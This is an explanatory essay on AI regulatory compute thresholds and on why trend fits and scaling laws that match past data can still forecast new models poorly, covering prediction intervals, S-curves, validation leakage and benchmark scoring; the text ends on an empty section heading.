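# How well the models behind AI regulatory thresholds predict new data

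## What a regulatory threshold assumes about future models

A regulatory threshold for artificial intelligence is a cut-off that determines which AI models carry extra legal duties. Most thresholds written into law so far are compute thresholds, which apply to every model trained with more than a stated amount of arithmetic. Developers train a model by running it over a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each step of arithmetic in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. The main alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do in tests. Several AI companies use capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

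Legislators set a threshold for models that nobody has built yet, so the threshold depends on forecasts about those models, even if nobody wrote the forecasts down.

### Counting training compute

For an ordinary language model the count takes one line. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two on the way through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the way back, when the training algorithm works out how to change that parameter. With P parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is roughly

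C ≈ 6 × P × D

In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) applies this rule to several unnamed models. One has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but designs that activate only part of the network at a time need a different count.

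The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their rated peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, or twice as many at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples.

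Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. Under the guidelines, a developer checking a model against the EU's 10^25 threshold adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities: the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away. The total excludes test runs for safety evaluation, failed experiments, and the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore owe much of its ability to compute that isn't counted in its own total.

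Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute) describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% more compute, and recounting after every small update would be burdensome. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the Commission's wider count probably suits current models better.

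The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really used 1.17 × 10^25. An error of this size matters to developers near the threshold, but it is small compared with the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

### The thresholds in law

| Measure | Cut-off | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
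|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that a model is "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties | In use, not legally binding |
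| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of closed models | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
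| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety protocols and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's October 2023 order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The article also covers SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois (with SB 315) then took up the idea.

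The EU's threshold has outlasted several of the models lawmakers had in mind. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, even though an amending law changed other parts of the Act that month. The same article requires the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Meanwhile, the power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory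 Powers*.

The European Commission can change a model's status on either side of the 10^25 threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue in the notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

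### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from "a handful of companies". In recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describe the number as an initial threshold, to be adjusted later (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

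As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26, so Heim and Koessler read the order as aimed at models more advanced than any that then existed. One developer had reported a model above the European threshold of 10^25, Inflection-2, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. On this reading, the two governments disagreed about whether the best models of 2024 already deserved scrutiny. Heim and Koessler think regulators should choose on that basis, setting the threshold at 10^25 if models like GPT-4 seem worrying once their developers have finished improving them, and at 10^26 if no current model does.

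None of these explanations derives 10^25 or 10^26 from a fitted model, such as a curve relating FLOP to test scores or test scores to damage. An unpublished calculation may exist, but the stated reasons are about which models were above or below the threshold at the time. Round powers of ten are adequate for separating models this way, but they give no information about how much more dangerous a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is than one at 5 × 10^24.

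The Commission intended the lower European threshold as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Recital 98 of the Act had already pointed to models with at least a billion parameters. The draft guidelines put the matching compute at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields noted, and the final version put it at 10^23. The tenfold increase followed from a different choice of sample, because the Commission judged that several of its reference models, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

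The eight remaining models used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, with a median of about 1.5 × 10^23. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and falls below the 10^23 threshold. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, is above it because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold holds up as a rough description of commercial practice in 2025, but the parameter count behind it does not track compute within the Commission's own sample.

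### Four predictions inside one number

A compute threshold assumes that training compute predicts capability. Loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises, but useful abilities are less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some of these cases still larger models recovered. Compute also predicts capability only among models of a similar kind. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a speech-transcription system, a chess player or a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do only its one job.

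A regulator cares about capability mainly because of what people might do with it, or what the model might do unprompted, so capability also has to predict harm. Heim and Koessler name three other things that affect how much harm a capability leads to: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people are able and willing to use it, and how well institutions cope with an attack or an accident. The same model could therefore pose very different risks in two countries.

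These steps lead from compute to loss to capability to risk, and error accumulates along the way. Suppose each quantity depends only on the one before it, the relations are linear, and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for social data. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so compute accounts for about 53% (0.73²) of the variation in risk. The numbers are invented, but they show why Heim and Koessler can accept each link and still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

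The relation between compute and risk must also hold for later models. Algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so a fixed amount of training compute produces more capable models each year. Improvements made after pre-training also increase capability, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. This forecast matters because a regulator can keep up with gradual change through periodic corrections, but not with a sudden one.

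Finally, the number of models above the threshold has to stay small enough for an authority to examine them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^25 training run at about $7 million and that of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, counting only the rented chips for the final run. They also cited an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $7 million run would cost half as much by late 2026, even without better methods. Bertuzzi wrote that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months.

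A threshold can fail on any one of these predictions while the others hold. Compute might track capability perfectly, and the regulator could still receive more notifications than it can handle. Or only five models a year might cross the threshold, but the dangerous model could be a sixth that falls just below it.

### Fitting the past and predicting new data

Evidence for any of the four predictions usually comes from a statistical model fitted to past data. Whether that model usefully predicts the next generation of AI is a separate question. For example, an analyst might plot the test scores of 40 AI models, all released by the end of 2024, against their training compute and draw the best-fitting line through the points.

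- In-sample fit is how closely the line matches the data used to draw it. Example: the line misses those 40 scores by 3 points on average.
- An out-of-sample test compares predictions with data that played no part in building the model. Example: on 20 models the analyst had never looked at, the same line misses by 8 points.
- A backtest is an out-of-sample test on the past. Example: the analyst redraws the line using only models released before 2024, predicts the scores of the 2024 models, and compares.
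- A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Example: "the next model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a 90% chance of scoring between 70 and 84."
- Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Example: if 14 of 20 new scores land inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 70%, and the intervals were too narrow.

For a legislator, only the out-of-sample figures matter much, because every model released after the law passes is new data. The models of most interest also tend to lie beyond the range of the analyst's data.

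### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but claim little for them as forecasts. They argue that a regulator first needs an easy way to separate the few models that deserve attention from the many that do not. They think compute does this better than any other available measure, mainly because of when and how people can measure it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. Companies do this anyway, since a large run costs millions of dollars and they have to book the chips. Capability tests need a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Early warning allows precautions during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*,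 propose that the duty to notify apply when a developer commits resources to pre-training.

Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many of its chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Checking is harder when a developer doesn't declare a training run. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem and discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters as possible solutions.

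A company that wants to stay under a benchmark cut-off might lower its model's score on that one test while losing little of the model's real ability. To stay under a compute cut-off, it has to train with less compute, which produces a weaker model for a given method. This makes compute cut-offs harder to evade deliberately, but the argument doesn't cover better training methods, which can produce a stronger model with the same compute. Heim and Koessler classify such improvements as ordinary progress rather than circumvention, though the distinction matters little to someone worried about what the model can do.

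Compute also correlates with spending, so a start-up or university laboratory that cannot afford a large training run stays out of scope without a special exemption, at least until prices fall far enough for it to afford one.

The cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a threshold should trigger a notification and a closer look, and capability tests should then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. Heim and Koessler point to regulators who already work this way. In the United States, environmental officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess its systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make the platform dangerous.

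A filter of this kind can succeed even if most of the models it flags are harmless. Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 20 lie above the threshold and 5 are dangerous. If all 5 are among the 20, the filter has caught every dangerous model and led to 15 unnecessary evaluations. It succeeds regardless of how well compute ranks the 20 against one another, or whether compute predicts their test scores to within 2 points or 20.

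A compute threshold can tolerate errors in only one direction. A harmless model above the threshold is evaluated, and in the EU its provider can contest the classification. A dangerous model below it doesn't trigger an evaluation, and the Commission's power to designate such a model helps only once somebody has noticed the danger. The case for tolerating errors also weakens as the duties become heavier. Heim and Koessler concede that the EU's requirements to mitigate risks and secure the model may appear to go beyond what a compute threshold should decide, and they want the codes of practice under the AI Act to tie specific safeguards to evaluation results.

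In a 2024 critique, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a sound proxy for risk and says thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what a threshold is for. Their reply is convincing on precision, since a first filter does not need to predict capability exactly from compute. It is less convincing on obsolescence, because even a rough filter needs dangerous future models to stay above the threshold, and few enough harmless ones to exceed it that someone can still examine each model.

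## Why a close fit to past data can still predict badly

A curve can match a few years of data closely and still miss the years that follow. Most of the known reasons come from forecasts of epidemics, oil production and the cost of manufactured goods, which have a longer record of failure than AI forecasts do.

### How wide a forecast from a straight line should be

In an invented example, an analyst records the compute of the largest training run in each of seven years, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.6 a year, a fourfold increase in compute. The residual standard deviation s, roughly the typical distance between a point and the line, is 0.3. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is about 0.96.

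The variance of the forecast error for a new observation at x₀ is

s² × (1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

n is the number of data points, x̄ is the average of their years, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those years from x̄. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the forecast year moves away from x̄. To get an interval, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* multiplies the square root of this variance by a value from the t-distribution, which is 2.015 for a 90% interval and seven points.

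With the years numbered 1 to 7, x̄ is 4 and Sxx is 28.

- One year ahead (x₀ = 8), the bracket is 1 + 0.14 + 16/28 ≈ 1.71. The standard error is 0.3 × √1.71 ≈ 0.39, and the 90% interval is about ±0.8 orders of magnitude.
- Five years ahead (x₀ = 12), the bracket is 1 + 0.14 + 64/28 ≈ 3.43. The standard error is about 0.56, and the interval is about ±1.1.

So the analyst's forecast could be wrong by a factor of 6 in either direction next year and by a factor of 13 in five years, even if the trend holds. The interval around a five-year forecast of 10^26 FLOP would include 10^25. R² does not measure this uncertainty, because it compares the scatter with the total rise. If compute had risen twice as fast with the same scatter, R² would be 0.99 but the intervals would be the same width.

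A chart may also show a narrower band, the confidence interval for the line itself, which leaves out the leading 1. In the example, that band is ±0.5 one year ahead. Unlike the interval for a new observation, it can shrink almost to nothing near the middle of the data if there are enough observations.

According to Penn State, the formula requires a linear relation, independent and normally distributed errors with equal variance, and a new point within the range of the data. A forecast of next year always fails the last condition, because next year is later than any date in the data.

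Suppose the slope halves to 0.3 just after the last data point. Five years later the forecast is too high by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32, and the outcome falls outside the interval. Ignoring random scatter, the errors in the first three years are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude, all within the widening interval. An official who checked once a year would see nothing clearly wrong until the fourth year.

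A structural break is a change in the relation between the variables, after which the line fitted to earlier data no longer applies. The formula does not account for such breaks. They can also be accelerations, as when AI capability began to improve faster in 2024.

Some of the danger comes from the assumption that each year's deviation from the line disappears the following year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that shocks persist. In their model, a random walk with drift, each year adds the average change plus a random shock, and later years start from wherever that leaves the series. The error variance τ years ahead, estimated from m yearly changes, is then

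K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. With six yearly changes and K = 0.3 (invented again), the 90% interval is about ±0.7 one year ahead and ±1.8 five years ahead. The halved slope would now fall inside it.

Farmer and Lafond backtested their model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each made from only six years of cost data. The errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicts, provided it assumed that shocks in neighbouring years were positively correlated. Without that correlation, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the observed errors, so part of the agreement is built in, but one value worked across 20 horizons, which is still impressive. The data included several structural breaks, and the forecasts remained useful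 on average. This is good evidence for extrapolating trends with wide intervals, but it covers only the cost of products such as transistors, polystyrene and milk, not what a product can do.

### Locating the top of an S-curve

Growth that reaches a limit often follows an S-curve, which speeds up, passes an inflection point and levels off. In the logistic curve, the most common version, the growth rate at level y is k × (1 − y/L), where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the growth rate stays close to k, so the curve is nearly exponential whatever the ceiling.

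Suppose a quantity stands at 5 and its ceiling is either 100 or 1,000. Its growth rate is 5% below k if the ceiling is 100, and 0.5% below k if the ceiling is 1,000. To tell these ceilings apart, the analyst would have to measure a slowdown of a few per cent, without knowing k in advance, in data whose noise may be larger than that.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ceiling can be even harder to estimate if the real process is not logistic. It constructs curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited, noise-free data from below that point would not reveal the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide confidence region for a ceiling estimated from early and middle data, even when the curve is known to be logistic. According to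 *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, some people don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early, with the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasters have similarly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production repeatedly. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least where growth slows steadily as the level rises. A forecast that AI progress is about to level off is suspect if it relies on a fitted S-curve.

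Outside knowledge helps prediction. In 500 simulation runs, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated k as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its value. I would not put much weight on either average, because the method assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

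A test scored from 0 to 100% has a known ceiling, which leaves one less unknown to estimate, but the ability it measures can keep improving after scores reach 100%.

### Trying many curves on few points

An analyst who is free to choose the curve can always improve the fit. A polynomial with seven coefficients passes through all seven points of the first example, so R² is 1, but with scatter of 0.3 in the data, its forecast one year ahead has a standard error of about 18 orders of magnitude. A quadratic is more tempting because it fits at least as closely as the straight line and can plausibly be explained as acceleration. With the same s of 0.3, its 90% interval five years ahead is about ±4.4 orders of magnitude, against ±1.1 for the line, because the effect of an error in the estimated curvature grows with the square of the distance.

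The usual formulas also calculate a curve's interval as if it were the only candidate, and people normally use them even when they have tried several curves and starting dates and reported the best one. If 20 useless variants each have an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

A scaling law can also fit past data closely and predict new data badly. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) finds that the parameters that best fit the observed learning curve generally do not extrapolate best, and it recommends judging parameters by their extrapolation error. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports two power-law fits that failed on larger runs. One failed before the extrapolation reached tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, and the other failed before it reached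 thirtyfold.

Forecasts become less certain the further they extend in compute, much as they do the further they extend in time. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows this with synthetic training runs, where the 90% band around the predicted loss widens as the forecast moves away from the small pilot runs. Even that band rests on the assumptions that the power law holds and that the floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes, is known.

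### Related models on both sides of a split

Cross-validation is a common defence against overfitting. The analyst shuffles the data and divides it into, say, five groups, then fits the curve to four groups and uses it to predict the fifth. This is repeated until each group has been predicted once. The test looks out-of-sample because each curve predicts only points that were not used to fit it.

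Suppose that 40 AI models come from eight families of five, and that the models in a family share a developer, training data and methods. If a test randomly splits the 40 models into five equal groups and predicts each group from the other four, the chance that a given model has no family member in the fitting data is about 1 in 2,350. Nearly every prediction therefore uses data from the same family, but a regulator needs predictions for a family that doesn't exist yet.

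Shuffling also lets AI models from 2025 help to predict those from 2023. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes this as filling in missing values. It says the method can still work for statistical models that predict a series from its own recent values, if the remaining errors are uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet here because sibling AI models are likely to share errors.

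Studies in other fields suggest how much a random split can overstate a model's accuracy. *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk* maps the risk of liver fluke in Peruvian sheep. The accuracy of one of its models fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when the validation accounted for the similarity between neighbouring places, although the model identified more of the infected areas. A similar change of test led Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) to the conclusion in their title, *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. For time series, *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that leakage in 10-fold cross-validation shifted the measured error by more than 20% in some settings.

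None of these percentages carries over to AI models, but the same remedy can be applied by holding out whole model families, or every model after a certain date or above a certain amount of compute.

### Record-setters and shared trends

Many charts of AI progress show only the models that set a record when they came out. This selection alone can produce a trend. Suppose every developer's model has the same true ability and test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best score will be 3.5 points above the true level with five developers and 5.6 points above it with 20, so the record rises by about 2 points although no model has improved.

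A line fitted to record-setting models may suit a regulator who wants to know what the best model can do with a given amount of compute. But it is poor at predicting how a typical model above a threshold performs, and the law covers every model above the threshold.

Farmer and Lafond started their hindcasts with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts' error rates therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and may be too low for a technology whose future is not yet known.

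A close fit can also mislead when an analyst uses one trend to explain another. Training compute, spending and test scores have all risen for years, and any two rising series will correlate. Suppose compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and scores by 6 points. A regression of scores on compute gives 10 points per order of magnitude, whether or not compute caused any of the gain. Spending or the number of researchers would fit about as well. If compute then stalls while training methods keep improving, the regression predicts no further gains, while extending the trend in scores over time predicts another 6 points a year. The fit to past data gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

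Checking whether scores jumped in the years when compute jumped is a better test than comparing their levels. But seven years of data contain only six yearly changes, so the test is weak.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts of technology costs based on calendar time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, which shows how hard it is to separate such drivers. Two forecasts that share a trend can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement adds little confidence.

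### Counting the same evidence twice

Cumulative data look smoother than the events behind them, because each total contains all the earlier ones. To measure how this affects forecasts, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and estimated how many people one infected person would infect at the start. When they fitted a standard model to cumulative case counts, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The estimates were about right on average, but the intervals were much too narrow, which is harder to notice than a wrong estimate.

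Published models of the West African Ebola epidemic show a pattern similar to the simulation's. According to *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the median confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in models that used counts for separate periods, such as weeks. That comparison covers only 16 estimates. In AI, the best score so far and the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP are also cumulative series.

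Backtests can also count the same evidence more than once when their forecast periods overlap. Suppose an analyst makes a five-year forecast from each of ten successive years. The ten forecasts cover 14 years of outcomes, which contain only two separate five-year periods. One unusual year in the middle affects five of the ten results. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts overlapped in this way, so they simulated their whole procedure many times, overlaps included, to see how much the errors would vary by chance.

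Measurements from a single source can also share errors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 of them from one programme at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Costa values these measurements but does not count them as 52 independent replications, because they rest on the same tasks and scoring methods.

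### What a sound test needs

The analyst should freeze the forecast before the outcome is known, including the formula, the data, the exact quantity to be predicted and the interval. Costa wants any dated forecast of AI progress to come with a frozen backtest protocol. The organisers of M3 and M4, two large public forecasting competitions, enforced something similar by keeping the final stretch of each series from the entrants. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the visible part of one series could still contain information about the hidden part of another, because the series did not share a common calendar. *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes software that looks for such leaks before organisers release their data.

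Testing a model on past data is weaker than testing it on new data, because the analyst already knows the outcomes and may have chosen the curve to fit them. A test on past data should at least use the data as they were at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for strictly reconstructing what forecasters could have known on each date, taking account of later revisions to the data. For AI, this means using the compute estimates and benchmark scores available on that date, without later corrections.

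Testing forecasts from one starting date is not enough, because the result may reflect a quirk of that period. The standard alternative is rolling-origin evaluation, which *The cost of ensembling* (2025) says is widely recognised as the most appropriate design. For example, the analyst fits the model to data up to 2020, forecasts 2021 and 2022, then moves the starting date forward a year and repeats. Each repeat can keep all the earlier data, which suits short series, or drop the oldest year, which helps if the relationship has changed. Farmer and Lafond found that more history improved their forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. After a structural break, older data could make forecasts worse.

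Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing a model's errors with those of simple benchmarks, starting with the naïve forecast that the next value will equal the last one. That forecast is too easy to beat when a series rises every year. Suppose scores rise by about 15 points a year and a complicated model misses by 6 points on average. The model looks excellent beside the naïve forecast, which misses by 15. But if simply assuming that last year's gain will repeat misses by 5, the complicated model is less accurate than that simple method.

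Finally, the test has to score the intervals as well as the central forecast. Checking only whether an interval contains the outcome is not enough, because a wide enough interval always will. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. In the example of the halved slope, with both forecasts centred on the same value, the straight line's interval is 2.2 wide and misses the outcome by almost 0.4, so it scores about 9.9. The random walk's interval is 3.7 wide and contains the outcome, so it scores 3.7. If the trend had continued, the straight line would have scored better, with 2.2 against the random walk's 3.7.

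One such result proves little, because even a forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will miss three or more times in ten independent forecasts about 7% of the time. Collecting ten non-overlapping five-year forecasts would take 50 years. Pooling many series, as Farmer and Lafond did, takes less time, but it assumes that the series all follow the same kind of random process.

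## Predicting test scores from training compute

Developers can often predict the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. Predicting the finished model's score on a particular test is harder, and predicting the score of another company's model from its training compute is harder still. A legal threshold sets the same number of FLOP for every developer, so it depends on predictions that hold across companies.

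### Scaling laws for loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that did come next, so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. When developers train models of one design with increasing amounts of compute C, the loss closely follows a power law:

L(C) = h + c / C^γ

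Here h is the floor, and developers estimate c and γ from their training runs. If γ were 0.05 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining loss above the floor by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the number of parameters P from the number of training tokens D. Researchers usually call their formula the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

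L(P, D) = e + a / P^α + b / D^β

The formula shows how best to divide a compute budget between P and D. Since C ≈ 6PD, choosing P also fixes D, and the loss is lowest when P grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, P and D should grow at the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. With the best division, the formula reduces to the simpler law in C, with γ = αβ/(α+β).

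Many developers train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla law's optimum, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines has about 21,000 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla law predicts that a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have different losses, even if they differ only in size and number of training tokens.

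In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit using data recovered from one of the paper's charts. They got different coefficients and argued that the published confidence intervals were far too narrow for the number of training runs. The power-law form still held, but small errors in an exponent matter over long extrapolations. Over four orders of magnitude, an exponent of 0.05 leaves 63% of the reducible loss, while 0.06 leaves 58%.

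OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and predicted the model's final loss from much smaller runs. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes the company as saying that its methods had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales". This was a forecast of new data, although OpenAI published it only together with the result. Unlike a regulator, OpenAI also controlled the design, data and training method of both the small runs and the large one.

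### From loss to a test score

Many tests are multiple-choice. The model gives the text of each option a probability, and it earns a point if the right option has the highest one. Suppose the right answer's probability is 0.002 in a small model, 0.02 in a medium one and 0.04 in a large one, while the most likely wrong answer has 0.003, 0.03 and 0.035. The loss on the right answer falls as the models get larger, but the small and medium models score 0 and the large one scores 1.

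Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this kind of scoring weakens the link to compute, using five model families and twelve standard multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the score compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

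Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from training compute mainly because of the wrong options. To predict whether a model will choose correctly, a forecaster has to predict how much probability it will give each wrong option, and the scaling law for loss contains no information about that. Partial credit doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, which gives a model credit for coming close, correlated with compute slightly less strongly than the probability it was calculated from.

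Scores are easier to predict when averaged over many questions and tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others, who found clearer trends in an average over dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks. Short tests also add noise. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a standard error of 4.8 points for a score on COPA, which has only 100 questions. The difference between two equally able models' scores on such a test would have a standard error of almost 7 points.

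Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers call them emergent. This is partly because a test score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

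Researchers disagree about whether this accounts for every jump. Schaeffer and others earlier attributed the jumps to the choice of metric and too few test questions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) adds that a steep but smooth curve looks like a step if only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points to jumps that remain under other metrics. Du and colleagues claimed in 2024 that scores become predictable only after the loss has fallen below a certain level. If so, small models that haven't reached that level can't be used to forecast scores.

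A finer measure than pass or fail can give earlier warning. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, which keeps improving even when nearly every attempt at the problem fails. But someone who wants working attack code needs every step to be right, so the pass-or-fail score may be closer to what worries a regulator. Regulators would still need to predict when that score will rise.

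### Forecasts within one training recipe

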